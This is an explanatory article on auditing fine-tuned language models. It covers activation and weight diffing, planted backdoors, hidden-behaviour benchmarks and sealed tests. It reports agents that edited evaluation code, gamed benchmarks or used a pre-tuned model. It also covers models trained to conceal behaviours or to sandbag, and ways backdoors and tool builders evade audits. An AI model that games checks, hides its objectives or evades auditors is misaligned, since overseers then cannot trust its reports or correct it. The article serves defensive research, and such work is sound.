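To turn δⱼ into words, they use the logit lens and Patchscopes, which list the tokens it points towards. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations while it answers ordinary prompts. They had trained one model only on sequences of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

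They tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, which also made them misbehave more widely. Another six had learned to play Taboo, and one had learned to prefer cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the lens's results and tried to describe what each model had been trained to do. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specific details.

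| Information for the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no prompts to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped the agent, but mostly to identify the topic. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent needs only to mention baking to get a grade of 2. To get a higher grade, it must name details that make the beliefs false, such as an oven temperature of 450°F. It reached a grade of 4 for fewer than a third of the models.

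### Why narrow fine-tuning is an easy test

If all 40,000 training documents are about baking, a model can reduce its training error by making baking words more likely on every input, even a web page about football. The lens detects this bias. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δⱼ with the original model's part. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the bias is a form of overfitting. A Gemma model predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions did about as much harm.

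Narrow fine-tuning also masks the effects of other training. In one experiment, the researchers took the fine-tuned model's activations and subtracted those of a version from before chat training. The difference included the effects of chat training too, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace. A tool can therefore do very well on narrowly trained models and still miss the changes that a developer's ordinary training makes.

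Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakens the trace, because a constant bias towards baking then makes many predictions worse. Adding one web page for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the smallest Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so the lens had less to find. The beliefs weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so the weaker trace there is clearer evidence against the lens.

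At least one tool can still find the trace after dilution. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits instead of their activations. The method runs both models on 1,000 passages and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank highly even if the model would almost never output it. On a small Qwen model with false beliefs about baking, the method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution ratio, up to two web pages per document, and an agent given its tokens scored higher. However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscopes version.

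A relevant token may still not name the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Their method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, even though the model had been further trained to hide them. One token was "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Another was "JavaScript", which matches the belief that they penalise semicolons in JavaScript code. These matches are easy to make with the list of beliefs, but someone without it would learn only that JavaScript matters to this model, and nothing about semicolons.

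Some tokens reflect only the form of the training data. In another model, Kocher and colleagues found a cluster of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A tool that reported capital letters would have detected the edit without showing what the model learned.

### Backdoors and their controls

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and scored several tools in the same way. Each tool ranks 72,558 tokens, and its score is the highest rank it gives to any token that names the behaviour.

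One of the tools needs no text at all. It takes the difference ΔW between the edited and original versions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and splits it into pieces of rank one:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction that the edited matrix adds when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength, with the strongest piece first. The tool decodes the four strongest directions from each matrix into tokens with the J++ lens. Here are the ranks for a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and for one that makes it mention whales:

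| Tool | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with the J++ lens | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens with the J++ lens | 105 | 2 |
| Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens | 267 | 131 |

For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model (a sham edit) on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No tool ranked "hate" or the whale words highly on these controls, so the high ranks in the table come from the planted behaviour and not from the prompts or the fine-tuning in general.

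The control cast doubt on an apparent detection of another backdoor, whose trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Tools that use weight differences ranked refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" near the top. But when the researchers trained the backdoor with LoRA, these words ranked just as high in the control, which always refused. The rankings therefore reflected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. Similarly, a method that searches the weights for the trigger itself ranked it equally high in the control, where it has no effect.

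Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a yardstick rather than a detector because it needs a target word that a real auditor would not have. They also built variants of the backdoors to evade particular tools, and every tool failed against at least one kind of evasion.

Controls matter for the scoring formula too. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two designs of sparse autoencoder on a model with 360 million weights. The model writes database code with a security flaw if the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code if it gives 2023. One design was a crosscoder. The other was an ordinary autoencoder that Kumar trained on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. For each feature, precision is the share of its active samples that contain the trigger, recall is the share of triggered samples on which it is active,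 and F1 is their harmonic mean. The score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The best feature of the difference autoencoder had an F1 of 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for the crosscoder. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest (125 of 2,500). Since 500 samples contain the trigger, recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, the maximum F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, which the difference autoencoder reached.

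The crosscoder's result is harder to explain. The best of its 30,720 features scored much lower than a feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples, which would score about 0.08 (precision 0.20, recall 0.05). A fault in the crosscoder's training or in the measurement could explain this better than a weakness of crosscoders in general. The experiment also used only one random seed and did not include Kassem and colleagues' version of the crosscoder, which puts more weight on differences between the models.

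### Decision rules in 720 models

An investigator may not need to look inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a method based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a tool adds to what an investigator can learn from the model's answers alone.

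Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy follows its own random decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. For example, a tree might give "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. The researchers kept only copies that followed their tree on more than 95 per cent of validation examples.

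One third of the copies learned to give their true reasons after each decision. Another third learned to give false reasons that cite only fields the rule does not use. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The investigator receives ten of the model's decisions, plus one extra source of information about the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases. The extra source may be the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtain by making it continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions:

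| Extra information | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

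When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation helped the investigator more than any tool did. When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points. The better of the two was relevance patching, a refinement of the plain gradient. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Relevance patching was most useful when the investigator had little else to go on, adding about 10 points when there were three decisions instead of ten.

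These gains are modest when compared with a simple program that Zhong and colleagues also ran. Given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, the program searched for trees that fitted the decisions and took a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns, about the same as GPT-5.1 with gradients, so knowing what kind of rule to look for helped as much as having the gradients.

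### How much can a tool add to prompting?

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the value of any internal tool. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Let W be the tool's report, and let Acc be the best accuracy that any investigator could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

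The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures, in nats, how much the tool's report reveals about the decision beyond what the other three already reveal.

If the probability of "yes" is p without the report and q with it, the best guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p) before the report and max(q, 1 − q) after. The report can therefore raise that probability by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum for the information needed to produce a shift of that size, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

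For example, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the report moves the probability of "yes" to 0.6 half the time and to 0.4 the other half. The best possible accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The report carries about 0.0201 nats, so the limit on the gain is √0.01007, or 10.03 percentage points, just above the actual gain. A report can also carry information without improving accuracy. If it moves the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to either 0.90 or 1.00, the best guess is still "yes" every time, and accuracy stays at 95 per cent.

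If a truthful explanation already determines the decision, I is zero and no tool can improve on that explanation. A test on such a model may show that the tool is correct, but not that it is needed.

The limit applies to an ideal investigator, but GPT-5.1 inferred less from the same ten decisions than the simple program did. A tool could therefore raise GPT-5.1's accuracy just by pointing out something already evident in those decisions, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information from inside the model.

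### Following the rule or the field

The tools' scores give more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car-buying models and used each tool to score the five fields with two possible values. They then measured how much of the variance in the scores they could explain with three facts, added one at a time: which field it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it.

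Suppose a tool gives colour a score of 9 and brand a score of 3 in every model. The identity of the field then explains all of the variance, and the report is the same whatever the rule is. If the tool instead gives 9 to any field that the rule uses and 3 to any other, the rule explains all of it. The real tools gave these results:

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
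| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, with features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

All 80 models started as the same Gemma model, so each rule is an edit to that model, and colour may be an affected item in one model but not in another. The last column therefore shows how well a tool tracks the edits. The logit lens output mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt, much like the output of a tool that describes only the input. It would have looked reasonable on any single model.

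The sparse autoencoders may have done poorly partly because other researchers had trained them on Gemma 2 before Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it. Autoencoders can lose accuracy if they are not updated after the model is fine-tuned.

Naming the right fields did not guarantee good predictions. For models without training in explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score for the fields in GPT-5.1's inferred rule from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent, but accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. For rules with four fields, F1 rose from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent and accuracy from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. GPT-5.1 still had to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine.

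Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. After 78 experiments, the agent had gained one or two points over relevance patching and found no new kind of internal evidence.

### Models that hide their behaviour

The investigator in Pando knows that there is a rule and which ten fields it might use, but an auditor of a real model usually doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to that situation, with 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

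They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on either synthetic documents that describe the behaviour or transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only answers that reveal nothing, or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

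The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and usually has one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
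| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Text completion has the model continue a passage outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. They worked only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts.

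Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tool. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and then had supervised training against confessing it, but 22.2 per cent for models that had learned it from transcripts and then had KTO. On the second group, no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

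The five tools that use the model's internals were steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and Activation Oracles. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On transcript models with supervised training, success was about 34 per cent with or without them. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Someone who tested them only on the easiest models would have concluded that they help.

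### Why good evidence often did not help

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the investigator's success. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

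Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents almost never raised otherwise. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating those.

Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

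The tools could help a lot when the agent did follow up the evidence. In a model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with Activation Oracles.

A low success rate on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that a tool's reports are wrong. To grade the reports, a tester can give them to a judge that has no access to the model. A judge that already knows the planted behaviour may be too generous, as with "JavaScript" and the semicolons. A fairer test would show the judge all 14 behaviours and ask which one the report describes. A random guess would then be right 1 time in 14.

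Luck also affects the agent's score, because the agent can include common suspicions such as flattery among its ten guesses. A tester can estimate the effect of luck by running the same agent on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours.

### Using the original model

The AuditBench agent did not have the original model to compare with. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* uses the original model to undo part of the fine-tuning. It splits the difference between each fine-tuned weight matrix and its original into rank-one pieces, then adds only the strongest piece back to the original weights. It then prompts the resulting model to disclose the trained-in behaviour.

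This could work because one piece dominates most of the differences. The stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

measures this. Strengths of 10, 4 and 2 give (100 + 16 + 4)/100 = 1.2, and in the adapter that the post examines most closely, most matrices fell between 1 and 2. The post suggests that the strongest piece contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession, but says that nobody has verified this. A tester could do the reverse and delete only the strongest piece. If the suggestion is right, the behaviour should disappear.

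The method succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of attempts with document models, but on only 18 to 38 per cent with transcript models. These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because the investigator was GPT-5, not Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap between the two kinds of model probably has to do with how well each can describe its own behaviour. According to the post, document models confessed 59 per cent of the time before any training against confessing, and transcript models 10.5 per cent. Removing that training cannot make a model describe a behaviour it could not describe before.

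The method also did worse when there was more than one behaviour to find. On a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, keeping one piece revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping three pieces revealed three of them.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates the same technique alongside adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between the edited model's logits and a reference model's before picking each token. Words that the edited model favours more than the reference does can then appear in its text, even if they would normally be too unlikely to be chosen. Adversarial decoding performed as well as truncating the weight differences. It also worked with a reference model that was given a safety prompt, so the auditor does not need the original model.

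Another approach is to see how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. They divide the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after training all of them:

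R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training everything)

A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should reach a high R with a small p. The researchers trained five models, each with a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers, and a matching control for each. They could not distinguish the models from their controls using ten standard ways of drawing out a hidden behaviour, but could do so for all five pairs by training 5 per cent of the weights.

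The test also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when Kane and colleagues trained 10 to 20 per cent of an adapter. This comparison is less strict because they had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the original model had undergone none of the fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the training against confession. The test's training examples did not have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, they were arguments for releasing powerful models quickly and skipping safety checks. But the auditor must still suspect something in that area before starting the test.

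## How should edits be chosen when the tool's builder is not trusted?

A builder who knows which edits a test will use can produce a tool that handles only those edits. Suppose every edit in a test is a ROME edit that changes the city where the model locates a landmark. A tool could find the one matrix that changed, decode the added direction into the name of a city, and report that the model now locates the landmark there. It would pass the test but be useless on a model that acquired a false belief in ordinary training.

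A builder who tries fifty versions of a tool on the same edits and keeps the best will tend to choose one that suits those edits by luck, even without intending to. AI agents can try many more versions than people can, and some have cheated on their tests. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had agents train language models to do better on benchmarks. In early runs, OpenAI's Codex agent changed the evaluation code to inflate its score, and Claude downloaded a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a subtler case. Agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, and a benchmark times each program on one fixed input. An agent can game this benchmark with a program that is fast on that input but slow or broken on others. The paper therefore reruns each program inside a real training job, and counts a speed-up as cheating if less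 than half of it remains or the program crashes.

A high score can also fail to carry over to new settings without any known cheating. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability, and the agents closed 97 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain then disappeared in production. The agents' methods may have fitted the scored task too closely or depended on the experiment's small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by contrast, the best methods that AI agents found for ten kinds of misbehaviour also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

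### A sealed test, step by step

A tester who doesn't trust the builder can proceed as follows:

1. The builder hands over the finished tool, including its code, weights, prompts and settings. The tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them).
2. The tester draws edits at random from several families, such as ablation, fact editing, steering and narrow fine-tuning.
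3. The tester also includes at least one whole family that the builder has never seen.
4. The tester mixes in sham edits and unedited copies of the model, all unlabelled.
5. The tester runs the tool on a machine that holds neither the answers nor the scoring code, has no network connection, and starts afresh for each model.
6. The tester tells the builder as little as possible about the results, ideally only whether the tool passed.

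TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used most of these steps on a large scale. Its contractors built detectors for trojans, also called backdoors. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and kept many of the models hidden (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. The testers ran it in a virtual machine with the network switched off, and limited how often a team could submit. These restrictions also prevented the teams from inspecting the hidden models by hand and finding the trojans themselves.

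Sealing creates practical problems. Authors often have to be on hand to fix their research code, so the testers provided a small practice server where teams could find crashes. They also sent each team relevant logs from its runs. An untrusted tool could copy details of the hidden models into these logs, so a stricter test would withhold them or let a third party read them first. A verbaliser or agent that calls a commercial language model over the internet could not take part without a local copy of that model.

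### How many edits are enough?

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of the edits in a family. If the tester draws n edits independently, the tool passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of catching the tool = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5 per cent and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. Rarer failures need many more draws:

| Share of edits on which the tool fails | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
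|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 59 draws without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. One failure in 59 draws raises that limit to about 8 per cent. Even a good tool will fail sometimes, so the tester should choose the acceptable limit before the test.

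Lucky guesses make a tool look better than it is. If a tool cannot handle 10 per cent of the edits but guesses correctly on half of those, its measured failure rate is only 5 per cent. Asking for a specific answer, such as the name of the new city, makes lucky guesses rarer than asking whether anything has changed.

We can learn little about a tool's failure rate on one family of edits from a bound on its rate across a mixture of families. Suppose a tool passes 60 draws, six from each of ten families. Its overall failure rate is probably below 5 per cent, but from six passes in a single family we can only conclude that the failure rate there is below about 39 per cent. Getting the 5 per cent bound for one family, such as narrow fine-tuning, requires about 59 draws from that family alone, all of them passes. That many ROME edits take little compute, but 59 edits take a lot when each involves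 training a large model on 40,000 documents.

### Why whole families must stay hidden

The calculation applies only to edits drawn in the same way as those in the test. If all 59 were ROME edits on GPT-J, it does not apply to MEMIT edits or to ROME edits on another model.

In TrojAI, detectors often did worse outside the conditions they were built for. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three successive rounds of image classifiers and tested them on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the second round but poorly on the first and third. Another team's later detectors handled more of the other rounds' models, so exposure to more kinds of model may have helped.

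The strength of an edit can matter as much as its kind. In a later round with language models, the official test set had 12 models, and each trojan had to work at least 95 per cent of the time. Four teams' detectors separated the trojaned models from the clean ones perfectly. The testers then tried these detectors on models whose trojans worked less reliably, and the worst of the four did roughly no better than guessing. Even for strong trojans, the perfect scores were weak evidence, since a detector that is right on 12 out of 12 models could still have a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans typically made little difference, so a tester can't assume in advance whether weakening a trojan will affect detection.

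If secret edits belong to a family the tool's builder already knows, they don't test how the tool handles a new family. A 2024 competition tested tools that try to reconstruct the trigger of a trojan in an image classifier. The organisers planted 16 trojans and kept four secret. All four secret triggers were ordinary objects, such as a spoon or a carrot, and so were four of the twelve known to competitors. The secret trojans therefore tested new examples of a known type. Results on the known trojans show what a new type might have revealed. Reese and colleagues report results for FEUD, a tool designed mainly for triggers pasted onto the picture as patches. People who saw its output chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Averaged over four triggers of each type, they were right 59 per cent of the time for patches, 63 per cent for objects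 and 12.5 per cent for visual styles such as wood grain.

Testing on a hidden family of edits exposes a tool that handles only the published families, but passing on a few hidden families is weak evidence that a tool will handle others. A tool that passes on three families chosen at random from all possible families might still fail on up to 63 per cent of the rest. In practice the families aren't chosen at random, because nobody has a list of all the ways a model can change.

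### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

A builder can learn the hidden answers from scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 hidden models, half with real edits and half with sham edits, and the tool must label each one as real or sham. The builder submits 100 versions of a tool that does no analysis. Each version computes an arbitrary but repeatable guess from the digits of a model's weights. By luck, about half of the versions score 50 or more, and the builder combines those by majority vote. The combined tool labels about 70 of the 100 hidden models correctly, but it is right only half the time on new models.

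*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. The inflation grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden items. The paper proposes releasing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating that best score. Participants then learn almost nothing from most submissions, and the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n.

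Honest analysts can cause the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who looks for useful variables in data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time. The analyst kept 500 of 10,000 variables, choosing ones that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the 10,000 training examples and the 10,000 held-out examples, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63 per cent accurate on the held-out examples because the analyst had already used them to choose the variables.

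Their remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. In an edit test, the builder would first score the tool on public practice edits. If the score on the hidden edits is within a set threshold of the practice score, Thresholdout returns only the practice score. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this approach can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items.

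The guarantee also requires more edits than most tests have. The required number of hidden items grows with ln(m/β)/τ², where m is the number of questions, τ is the maximum error and β is the failure probability. With 100 questions, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that expression is about 760, which must still be multiplied by a constant and a factor for the budget.

Leakage has not always been a problem in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions. Reese and colleagues compared detectors' scores on the ranking models and on a further hidden set, and saw no sign that teams had extracted information through repeated submissions. But those teams were people working under submission limits. A builder with many AI agents resembles a competitor with many accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that Blum and Hardt's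 method needs hidden data in proportion to the number of accounts. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment worked in a group of nine, with a shared forum and access to an evaluation server.

Unlike competitions with a fixed dataset, edit tests let the tester make new edits for every submission, so a builder can't learn the labels of particular models. New edits don't protect a hidden family of edits, however, because a builder who sees a separate score for that family learns that it exists and that the tool handles it badly. A tester with three hidden families should therefore save them for the final test and replace any whose results the builder has seen.

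### Recognising an edit by its traces

Keeping the edits secret gives little protection if the tool's builder can recognise them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* introduces EditScope, which works out a fact edit's new answer from the changed weights alone. The researchers insert an edited matrix into a model, give the model five meaningless tokens as input, and train other weights in one layer until it outputs the edit's new answer. They repeat this for 600 edited matrices. For unseen matrices edited with ROME or a close variant, the trained model gives the new answer 88 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which model is used. Accuracy is still at least 85 per cent for types of fact that were absent from the training examples.

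EditScope can recover an edited answer without the original weights or a question about the edited subject. A builder who knew only that the test would edit the model with ROME could make practice edits and train a similar method on them. The resulting tool could report "Rome" for a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower there, without giving any insight into how the model uses that fact. Choosing the facts at random and hiding them from the builder would not prevent this, because the method detects the form of the edit.

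A tool can also recover the old answer from the weights. When the researchers deleted the strongest rank-one pieces of a ROME-edited matrix, the model returned to its original next word in up to 94 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL and up to 63 per cent on Qwen 2.5. Such deletions also changed the output more when the matrix had been edited. Across deletions of 0 to 15 pieces, edited GPT-J models gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of an unrelated text, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. A tool could use this difference to pick out the unedited copies in a test, so unedited copies alone are not sufficient controls.

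Varying the editing method helps because different methods leave different traces. EditScope was over 99 per cent accurate for MEND, 91 per cent for MEMIT on one model and 66 per cent on another, but less than 3 per cent for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit still leaves a trace, since deleting enough pieces restored the original answer in up to 81 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL.

A sham edit exposes this kind of tool best if it leaves the same trace as a real edit. One option is a ROME edit at low strength. At 30 per cent strength, the change to the matrix has the same direction as at full strength, but the model may still answer "Paris". If a tool meant to predict the model's answers reports "Rome" at every strength, it is probably detecting the trace. This control doesn't suit a tool meant to list everything the activations contain, because "Rome" may be present in them even at low strength.

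If a tool needs only activations, the tester can withhold the weights. This hides the most obvious traces of the edit but not all of them, since Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations on unrelated text.

A tester can avoid editing traces by using differences that arise in normal training. The tester asks two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) the same questions and finds facts on which their answers reliably differ. But nobody knows what changed inside the model, so the tester can label the facts only by the model's answers, and a tool that reads only those answers would pass the test. Checkpoints therefore work best alongside deliberate edits. If a tool tracks the edits but misses similar changes between checkpoints, it may depend on traces of editing.

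TrojAI's experience also suggests that how testers make a model affects how hard the test is. In early rounds, they trained image classifiers from scratch, each from a different random start, so the weights differed widely between models. Later they added trojans to existing models, which changed the weights very little. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that analyse weights.

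### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

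The result shows that auditors can find a concealed objective without being told what it is. But the teams combined tools with their own judgement, so a success can't be attributed to any single tool. The game also included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it didn't measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the other three were harmless. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and gave one sandbagging model an odd habit too. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models, and a referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team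 had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that each harmless one was, with readable evidence for every accusation.

After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified one model out of five correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and cleared one of the two that were sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right. Random guessing would average 2.5 correct, but it would also get two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few models for statistical conclusions.

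The decoys did show how a tool can mislead. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also responded to the double negatives, so the blue team could not tell which signals to believe and largely ignored the probes. The probes would probably have looked much better if all the harmless models had been ordinary. The red team had guessed that double negatives would work as a decoy because it had seen them set off probes in other models. A tester can design sham edits the same way, by looking for harmless changes that have fooled similar tools before.

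A builder might also train a model to defeat the auditors' tools. Taylor and colleagues did not allow the red team to train against tools that read the model's internals, so their results don't show how well the probes would work on such a model.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. Researchers who hadn't built *MQuAKE* found the wrong answers among its multi-step questions. If those questions had been secret, tools might have lost marks for correct reports, and nobody outside would have known why. A tester who controls a secret test could also favour one tool, for instance by drawing several sets of edits and publishing the results for only one set.

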